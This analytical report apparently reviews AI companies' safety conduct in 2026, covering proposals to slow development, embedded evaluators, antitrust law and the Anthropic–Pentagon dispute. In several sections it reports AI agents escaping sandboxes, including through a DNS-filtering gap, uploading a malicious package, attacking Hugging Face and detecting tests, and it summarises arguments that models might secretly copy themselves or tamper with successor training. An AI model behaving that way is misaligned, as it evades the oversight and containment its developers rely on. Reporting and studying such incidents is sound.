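Amodei calls his proposal "pacing the frontier". Companies would keep training models and making progress, but take enough time to make each model safe. Outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

He still thinks a pause in 2023 would have gained little, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Two developments in 2026 convinced him that companies should slow down now. AI began to speed up its own development, at Anthropic and elsewhere, and he feared it could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. Then OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and he argued that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it.

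His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives a team of outsiders continuing, employee-like access. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents and examines how the company trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic promised to take this step alone and asked governments to require it of other companies.
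2. **Coordination among democracies' companies.** Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because agreements between competitors can be illegal.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones as far as they can, and take seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

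The step that Anthropic promised to take alone does not slow anything down. Evaluators can report that a company is racing, but they cannot stop it. Amodei values evaluators because they would let companies check whether others keep later promises to slow down.

Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as also ruling out further restraint by the company on its own. In Gan's model, restraint by a single company still lowered the overall risk, but that company had no income to lose.

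### What rivals said

Altman replied within a day, writing, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). He said that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access, and that pacing had been a main topic inside the company for weeks. Musk posted only "Dario is right" and made no commitment on behalf of SpaceXAI.

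Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already said in January that he would favour a pause if every competitor joined. According to Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed a few days after Amodei's essay that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The three companies were therefore talking before the public exchange. Neither Altman's reply nor Musk's set a limit on speed.

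### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI had slowed down before Amodei asked. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that on 18 August the company paused some frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. Axios described this as a two-week pause in some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning.

The second pause followed an incident on 20 September. An agent that OpenAI was training to look up information tried to reach a search engine directly and failed. It then found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses, and used it to contact a public chatbot outside the sandbox. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After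 Agents Probed Government Sites* also connects the pause to agents' unexpected probing of government websites.

OpenAI paused training and testing of its newest models, and their use with tools, until 1 October. ChatGPT and the company's developer service continued as normal. OpenAI also abandoned the training run in which the escape happened and planned to start a new one with more safety measures. The old run had already penalised the model for this kind of escape, so OpenAI could not simply add that penalty and continue.

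The pauses led to lasting changes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says that frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The September alarm took about 18 minutes to reach a person, so detection is now the slower step. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

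OpenAI gave something up each time it paused, and it did so without waiting for its rivals. But the two pauses together lasted less than four weeks, while Amodei hopes to gain a year or two. OpenAI also paused to make repairs after an accident. Stopping to fix a leaking sandbox is different from deciding in advance to improve models more slowly, because the company can continue at full speed once the repair is done.

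### What Anthropic did, and what everyone released

Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models escaped test environments run with outside partners and reached real computers. In one, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software. Two of the affected companies did not notice until Anthropic told them. According to 北京商报, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work, froze the settings of some training environments and paused training it considered non-essential. According to Zarkesh, it also delayed its next large training run.

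Companies still kept releasing new models. Meta introduced Muse Wonder on 12 October. Anthropic followed with Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in early November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper version in mid-November. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5.2 first and Astra second among the leading models on 17 November.

These releases do not break Amodei's plan, which never asked companies to stop. But nobody has said how fast models would have improved without pacing, so outsiders cannot tell whether companies have slowed down. One discouraging sign is that the group whose findings ABC News reported in November thought Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier.

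On 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. The pause is stronger evidence of restraint than the essay, because the company acted alone and gave up possible sales. It also goes further than investors would expect from Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus. However, a company that pauses releases can still train stronger models and use them internally.

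### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic began to carry out its promise on 15 October by giving employee-like access to a team from METR, the nonprofit that had already reviewed its risk reports. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators received company equipment and a place to work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. The company says evaluators should not own shares in a developer or depend on it financially.

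The first results came three weeks later. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, though METR had doubts about the early-warning threshold. METR's second report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covered how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

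Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. That explanation fits a safety motive and a business motive equally well, and readers cannot tell which mattered more. The redactions are also a problem for the plan, because a rival deciding whether to slow down would want to see this sort of evidence about Anthropic's pace. METR can at least tell readers when a conclusion depends on material they cannot see.

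OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo studies whether models secretly work against their developers, Transluce is a nonprofit lab that studies how models behave, and Goodfire analyses models' internal workings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the agreements. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) compares all four.

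| Company and evaluator | What the evaluator examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Risks from Anthropic's models, including faster AI research | Anthropic can require redactions |
| OpenAI: METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | The first phase covers only that run |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert safeguards, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI must approve which employees they talk to |
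| OpenAI: Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar faults | Six weeks; no published results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| OpenAI: Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's own researchers |

Altman had promised employee-like access, but Transluce says its access is "not comparable". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

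Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so. OpenAI answers that nobody has yet set standards for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Mowshowitz welcomes the voluntary programme but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge. In its announcement, OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and does not mention the pledge.

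Karpf asked who would pay evaluators, and Transluce's terms offer a partial answer. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. However, OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish a record of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and the safety committee of OpenAI's foundation will receive the unredacted report.

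### Limiting a model at some cost

A company can also release a model to only some customers. Anthropic did this with Mythos, delaying its general release so that selected organisations, such as the makers of Firefox, could fix their software before attackers had the same tool. The delay is on Amodei's list of costly safety decisions.

Restricting a model helps only until someone else offers a similar one. That may take less than a year, judging by the gap between open-weight and closed models. Hospitals and water companies with old computer systems may need much longer to install fixes.

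The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October. The Next Web reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, while its predecessor had scored 33%. Moonshot therefore gave up about a sixth of the possible improvement over the earlier model.

Moonshot accepted a measurably weaker product, which counts against the claim that Chinese developers will never limit themselves for safety. But the new model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor. Moonshot also published the weights on 4 November, so a skilled user could train the model further on the missing material.

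### Why keeping a model inside is not enough

On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and found them hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought they could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

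Restricting a model to internal use prevents some harm, because a criminal cannot ask it for help with a pathogen unless someone steals or leaks it. But a model that pursues its own aims can cause damage without customers, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on models OpenAI had not released.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst dangers arise long before release. A misaligned model that helps with a company's research might secretly run copies of itself on the company's computers, or tamper with the training of its successor. Tests of the finished model just before launch would come too late to prevent this. They would also miss faults outside the model, such as a monitoring system that does not cover every computer.

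Models also increasingly recognise tests and may behave better during them. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December that, in 96% of cases, an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an alignment test. A company can get better evidence by watching how a model behaves in ordinary internal work, but the model already has some freedom to act by the time it is doing that work.

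Keeping a model internal can even speed up the race. The company loses sales, but its researchers can still use the model to build the next one, and computing power that would have served customers can go to research. Rivals and the public also see less of what the company can do. Under Transluce's agreement with OpenAI, the public would learn nothing directly about the internal models Transluce tests, which are likely to include the most capable ones.

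Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold models back. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Of these measures, only slower development addresses the danger a model poses before anyone outside the company uses it.

### When slowing down together is illegal

The second step of Amodei's plan runs into antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, as illegal whatever the reason. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

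A company that slows down on its own does not break this rule, because it has made no agreement with a competitor. Rivals can also usually share safety research or work together on technical standards. An agreement between them to hold back better models until a set date is much riskier, because customers would lose improvements that competition would have brought them.

A joint promise by AI companies to slow down may violate antitrust law even if their motive is safety. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had barred its members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous work. The court held that a group of competitors cannot defend such a ban by arguing that competition is harmful. AI companies would be making a similar argument if they defended their promise by saying that racing makes AI dangerous.

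This uncertainty can also discourage cooperation that is legal. A Lawfare analysis argues that real and perceived antitrust risk already deters frontier developers from working together on safety, and that the problem is most severe for a coordinated pause.

Amodei asked for a narrow waiver that would let competitors hold certain safety conversations. Governments would only need to permit the talks, not join them. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or new legislation. But Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes AI companies asking Congress and regulators for a broader exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The term "moat-digging" suggests that the administration saw the request as an attempt to keep competitors out. An American waiver would not settle the matter in Europe. Constantin notes that Brussels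 stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004.

### The lawsuit of 18 September and the case against an exemption

Four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California on 18 September. In *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, they allege that the companies illegally agreed to improve their competing products more slowly. They want the court to ban the agreement and award customers three times their losses.

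The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements, according to Stan, and contains no leaked emails or secret witnesses. It treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the response to it as acceptance. It presents his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk, and OpenAI's decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent. It does not claim that the companies' fears about safety are fake.

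The plaintiffs have to prove an agreement, and executives who say the same thing in public have not necessarily made one. The executives' statements did not specify a speed or date, and at least two of the four companies released stronger models within two months. Those releases help the companies in court but weaken any claim that the industry has slowed down.

Several critics think the companies do not need an antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao call the request for one a "ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues from a corporate lawyer's point of view that existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate suggests.

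*AI & Antitrust* (2026), published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, reports antitrust experts' views on whether AI companies should get an antitrust exemption to cooperate on safety. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators. One warned that industries have long used safety as cover for standards that restrict competition. Another wanted guidance because the Supreme Court's *Professional Engineers* decision made them doubt that agencies could weigh safety benefits against lost competition under current law.

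Companies can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which it says whether it intends to challenge a plan. A favourable letter would give them some reassurance, and its terms could bar them from discussing prices and launch dates in safety talks. But customers could still sue, as the *Buist* plaintiffs did. Congress could prevent such suits by passing an exemption, so companies might want one even if regulators were friendly.

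One of the Chamber's experts preferred to regulate frontier AI in advance because its major developers had shown that they lacked the incentives to keep it safe. A legal limit on the pace of development would bind every company, and none would need to make a deal with a rival.

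## Military and surveillance use: where companies draw the line

A developer can keep improving its models and still refuse to sell them for certain purposes. The US military is an especially hard customer to refuse, because it can punish a company that refuses, as well as buy from someone else. In early 2026, Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the government tried to cut the company off from all federal work.

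### How the rules loosened

OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024. The company then deleted that phrase but still forbade customers to develop weapons or harm people with its models. It said it wanted clearer rules and that some national security work suited its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was building with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. By the end of that year it was working on defences against drones with Anduril, a weapons maker.

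Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that broke internationally accepted norms. Thousands of its employees had protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google dropped the promise in February 2025. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, explained that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. When Hassabis and his co-founders sold DeepMind to Google in 2014, they secured a promise that the military would never use DeepMind's technology.

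Meta's licence for its open-weight Llama models banned military, warfare and espionage uses. In November 2024, Meta made an exception for American agencies and defence contractors, and it later included some allies. It argued that the world should build on American open models instead of Chinese ones. Days earlier, journalists had reported that researchers linked to China's army had adapted an old Llama model for military intelligence. Meta could not take the model back, so its ban depended mostly on users' willingness to comply.

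SpaceXAI never had a general ban on military use, though its rules forbid weapons of mass destruction. It presented its first government sales, in July 2025, as a service to the country. Its parent company, SpaceX, was already a large military contractor.

Anthropic relaxed its rules too. From June 2024 it let selected agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, and by January 2026 its terms for the Pentagon also allowed offensive cyber operations. This fits its view that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments in AI. The company was already doing a good deal of military work when it first refused a request.

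### The contract and the two refused uses

The fullest public account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. OpenAI, Google and xAI won agreements of the same size.

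That autumn, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's AI portal. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and attacks targets without a person deciding.

Amodei gave different reasons for the limits on weapons and surveillance. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to control weapons, given the harm a mistake could cause. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible forms of monitoring that existing law does not address. For example, American agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing from data brokers without a warrant, and a capable model could combine those records into profiles of millions of people.

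Both limits were written into the terms, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. It could not block the Pentagon's users or see what they typed into Claude, so it might never have known if the Pentagon had broken the terms.

### The ultimatum

In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his staff at the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract. When he met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the wording.

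Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon's partners. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which can force companies to supply the government, to obtain Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential.

Amodei refused on 26 February. He accepted that military decisions belong to the military, but said the company could not "in good conscience" agree, and he offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the supply chain label and barred every military contractor from "any commercial activity" with the company, even work unrelated to defence. The government normally applies this label to suppliers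 from hostile countries.

The official justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, dated three days after the announcement. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. But Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model after delivering it. The government later dropped Michael's claim and argued instead that Anthropic might sabotage a future version.

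Michael also accused Anthropic of demanding an "approval role" in operations. He later said that, in a December meeting, the company had suggested the Pentagon could call it in real time to request an exception to its limits. And he objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) identifies the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the deadline that Anthropic did not object to that use of Claude.

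The two sides were still negotiating after the announcement. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote that they were "very close here".

### What rivals accepted

xAI had agreed to all lawful uses in classified systems a few days before Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of Hegseth's post. Altman said he wanted to calm the dispute and asked the Pentagon to offer every company the same terms.

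OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon allows its models to be used for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. Critics pointed out that the department writes that policy. OpenAI answered that the contract refers to the rules in force when it was signed, so later changes would not loosen the limit. After an outcry, Altman admitted that the rushed deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Within days OpenAI added a ban on intentional surveillance of Americans, including through personal data the government buys.

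Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff, and later apologised for its tone. The amended wording on surveillance comes close to what he had wanted, although the word "intentional" leaves room for data the military collects by accident. OpenAI also runs its models on cloud servers with its own safety filters, so it may be able to block a forbidden use. Anthropic could not do this, although Michael had thought it could and described that kind of control as a threat.

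Google followed in April. The Information reported that Google's contract allows use for any lawful government purpose. The parties agreed that the models were not meant for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no right to veto lawful operations.

| Company | Earlier rule | Change | Terms for the Pentagon in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
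| Anthropic | Limits on weapons, surveillance and intelligence work | Exceptions for selected agencies from June 2024 | Offered everything except mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare; the Pentagon refused |
| OpenAI | General ban on military use | Removed the ban in January 2024 | All lawful purposes, with written limits on both subjects |
| Google | Pledge against weapons and some surveillance | Removed the pledge in February 2025 | Any lawful purpose, with stated limits but no veto |
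| Meta | Licence banned military use and espionage | Exception for US defence work from November 2024 | Agencies and contractors can run its open-weight models themselves |
| SpaceXAI | No general ban on military use | None | All lawful uses |

By June, the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Grok and ChatGPT became available on the portal on 31 August. By mid-September, the department expected to have all its classified AI work off Claude by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

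### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism of the government and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand.

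The older of the two laws concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system, and Lin found that Anthropic did not fit that description. The law also did not let Hegseth ban contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. Lin doubted that officials feared sabotage. Michael had kept negotiating, and by April the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's new Mythos model. Lin's ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

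The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, heard the challenge under a broader law from 2018. In April it refused to suspend the designation, contrasting "financial harm to a single private company" with the military's needs during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it ruled two to one for the Pentagon.

The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that this risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic may be unable to change a delivered model, but it shapes each new version through training, and the Pentagon cannot use old versions forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law is about deceptive acts such as sabotage and that Congress did not mean it to cover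 a supplier that openly enforces its terms.

The two courts also disagreed about free speech. The D.C. judges thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, regardless of its opinions. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without losing its clearance, which supports that view. Lin's view better explains the ban on unrelated business, since a buyer worried about its own computers has no need to stop its contractors from using Claude elsewhere.

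Both rulings still apply. The Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*), but Lin's ruling blocks the wider ban on federal agencies and contractors. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the decision gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). By 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear it. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

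### Who should set the limits

Suppliers often refuse to sell for particular purposes. Several drug companies, for instance, do not let American prisons use their products in executions. A government that dislikes such terms can buy from another supplier. Lin made this point in March, writing that "the Department of War could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*.

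Anthropic's knowledge of how Claude fails strengthens the case for refusing to let it control weapons, because a developer can reasonably decline to sell a model for a job it thinks the model will do badly. That reason would disappear if Claude became reliable enough. The Pentagon also tests models itself and knows much more about combat, so Anthropic's judgement isn't necessarily better.

The objection to surveillance does not depend on reliability. Amodei thinks the law permits too much, and a chief executive has no more authority on that question than any other citizen. But his refusal to help did not change the law or prevent the government from conducting lawful surveillance.

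Supporters of the Pentagon answer that elected leaders and the officials who report to them must decide how to fight a war. America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a supplier that can withhold or restrict critical technology is a danger even if it means no harm. The pro-Trump think tank was the only outside group to file a brief for the government in the D.C. case. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes acting attorney general Todd Blanche as saying that control of operations belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company".

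This argument is strongest in an emergency, because a commander facing incoming missiles cannot call Anthropic to ask for an exception. A fixed limit causes less trouble than case-by-case permission, since the military can plan around it and use other software for the excluded tasks. But a military that depends heavily on one model may not have other software ready.

The phrase "all lawful uses" also gives the executive branch wide discretion. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons, and the department can rewrite it. A supplier that accepts the phrase must therefore trust future officials as well as current ones. Congress could set firmer limits that would bind the Pentagon whichever company it bought from, so company executives would not need a veto.

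None of this explains why a supplier that refuses should lose other customers. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the Secretary's demands or become a "national security threat". In October, a bipartisan group of 17 former officials also warned in a legal brief that the D.C. ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", Vincent reported.

### Does refusing matter if a rival says yes?

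The Pentagon took about seven months to replace Claude in classified work, so Anthropic's refusal did little to keep AI out of the military. Anthropic also lost whatever influence it had as a supplier. Outsiders don't know whether the Pentagon ever wanted Claude for the two uses Anthropic refused.

Anthropic's refusal may have improved the terms other companies got. OpenAI and Google each have written limits on the same two subjects, and OpenAI tightened its wording only after a public outcry that the dispute had helped create. But OpenAI's staff already shared many of Anthropic's concerns, so OpenAI might have asked for limits anyway.

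If all the leading developers had refused together, the Pentagon would have had to accept their limits or use weaker models. But each company had a reason to agree when the others refused, because it could win the business they gave up. The government made a joint refusal even less likely by punishing the first company to refuse.

Some engineers would refuse to build a surveillance system even if refusing changed nothing, because they think it wrong to take part. They don't need to show that nobody else will build it. But Anthropic justifies its existence by its effect on the world, so the effect of refusing matters more for Anthropic than for those engineers.

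### What the refusal cost and gained

The lost contract was worth $200 million in total, an amount Anthropic earned in about 26 hours at its third-quarter rate. The indirect losses could be larger. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about the designation, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration.

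Anthropic told the California court that the full set of bans would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". It was asking the court for protection, so it had a reason to give a high estimate. Its revenue for the year should be at least $50 billion if the fourth quarter matches the third, so a loss of $2 billion would be about 4%. Lin suspended the widest bans after a month, and the real loss was probably smaller, perhaps between $100 million and $2 billion. This range is a rough guess because Anthropic has not published its revenue from defence contractors. Its total revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the designation.

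Anthropic risked much more than it was likely to lose. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all work for the military, and Anthropic depends on them for nearly half its sales and much of its computing power. If the ban on commercial activity had survived and applied to them, it could have crippled Anthropic. Hegseth had threatened to cut the company off from the Pentagon's partners before Amodei refused, and Amodei could not know that a judge would intervene. This makes the refusal some of the best evidence that Anthropic will put a principle ahead of sales. But the principle was narrow and allowed offensive hacking. On 24 February, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, Anthropic also removed its promise to stop developing models it could not make safe.

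The public reaction helped Anthropic. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store that weekend, while many people deleted ChatGPT. But forecasters still expected Claude to have far fewer users than ChatGPT.

Anthropic also gained unusual allies. Clearinghouse lists briefs supporting it from former military leaders, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, technology trade groups, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. Many of these supporters were defending free speech or their own contracts and took no position on what Claude should do. The support from OpenAI and Google employees may help Anthropic most commercially, because it competes with those companies for researchers.

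## Consumer products, jobs and data centres

People may talk to an AI company's chatbot, compete with its agents for work or share a power grid with its data centre, though most will never deal with its military contracts. How a company makes money explains much of how it treats these people, because it determines which products the company sells and whose attention it needs. It explains less about the worst consumer scandal of 2026, and almost nothing about data centres, which every developer needs.

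### Advertising

On 9 February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT for American adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. OpenAI (2026) promised that ads would not influence answers and that advertisers would not see conversations. MediaPost's *Ads Are Coming To, Well, Me With Strict Guardrails, Search-Like Format* lists a more unusual promise, not to optimise ChatGPT for the time people spend on it. OpenAI also keeps ads away from conversations about health or politics and from accounts it identifies as belonging to minors.

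OpenAI's advertising business grew fast. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) says ads were bringing in $1 billion a year by the end of August and helping to pay for a free service with more than a billion weekly users. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that the rate was $2 billion before the holidays and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, a peak that may not last. That is 4% to 6% of OpenAI's revenue.

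The University of Sydney's *OpenAI will put ads in ChatGPT* (2026) asks whether voluntary safeguards will hold once advertising becomes central to the business. It isn't central yet, at 6% of revenue, but OpenAI's total revenue has stalled, which makes a growing source of income hard to restrain. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, expresses doubt that a model can reliably identify sensitive topics among billions of personal questions. If 2% of 2.5 billion daily messages were sensitive and the filter missed 1% of those, ads could appear beside 500,000 sensitive messages a day.

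Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep Claude free of ads. The company's *Claude is a space to think* gives the example of a user who can't sleep. An assistant without advertisers would look for the cause, but advertising would add a reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic argues that even ads outside Claude's answers would reward the company for keeping people talking, when the most useful conversation might be short.

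The argument is sound, but the promise costs Anthropic little. By one forecast for 2026, Claude has about a seventh as many American users as ChatGPT. If Claude earned as much per user from ads as ChatGPT did at its Cyber Monday rate, the ads would bring in roughly $440 million a year, or about 0.7% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace. Anthropic also leaves itself room to change the policy, saying it will explain its reasons if it needs to "revisit this approach".

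As their reliance on advertising income would suggest, Meta and Google both use their AI products to support their ad businesses. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI to personalise ads in most countries. Google puts ads in the AI answers on its search page, though Demis Hassabis said in January 2026 that Google had no plans to put ads in the Gemini app.

### Sexual content, companions and minors

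| Company | Sexual content and companions | Minors |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Bans explicit content and erotic chats; sells no companion | Claude is for adults only, but business customers can build products for minors under extra rules |
| OpenAI | Planned erotica for adults, then shelved it in March 2026 | Accepts users from 13; separate teen version since August 2026 |
| Google | Bans explicit content in Gemini; licensed technology from the companion company Character.AI in 2024 | Accepts teenagers, and younger children under parental supervision |
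| Meta | Offers AI characters, including romantic role-play for adults | Paused teenagers' access to the characters in January 2026 |
| SpaceXAI | Introduced flirtatious animated companions and a "spicy" image mode in 2025 | Accepts users from 13 with a parent's permission |

In October 2025, Sam Altman announced an "adult mode" that would allow erotica in ChatGPT, a product that many people would have paid for. OpenAI delayed it twice, then shelved it after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). OpenAI said it wanted to study explicit chats and emotional attachment first, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that OpenAI's age-estimation system at one point mistook about 12% of minors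 for adults. In September the product still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). The decision doesn't show that OpenAI put safety ahead of money, because investors also objected, and they may have thought that erotica would drive away more profitable customers.

Anthropic's written rules are stricter. Its *Usage Policy* forbids erotic chats and non-consensual intimate images, but allows customers to build companion apps on Claude if the apps tell users they are talking to an AI.

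People seem to use Claude and ChatGPT for companionship at similarly low rates. In 2025 Anthropic found that companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of conversations with Claude. In an OpenAI study that year, games and role-play made up 0.4% of ChatGPT messages, and relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9%. The two companies' categories don't match exactly. Much of the difference in harm between the two products probably comes from ChatGPT's far larger audience.

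### The flattering update

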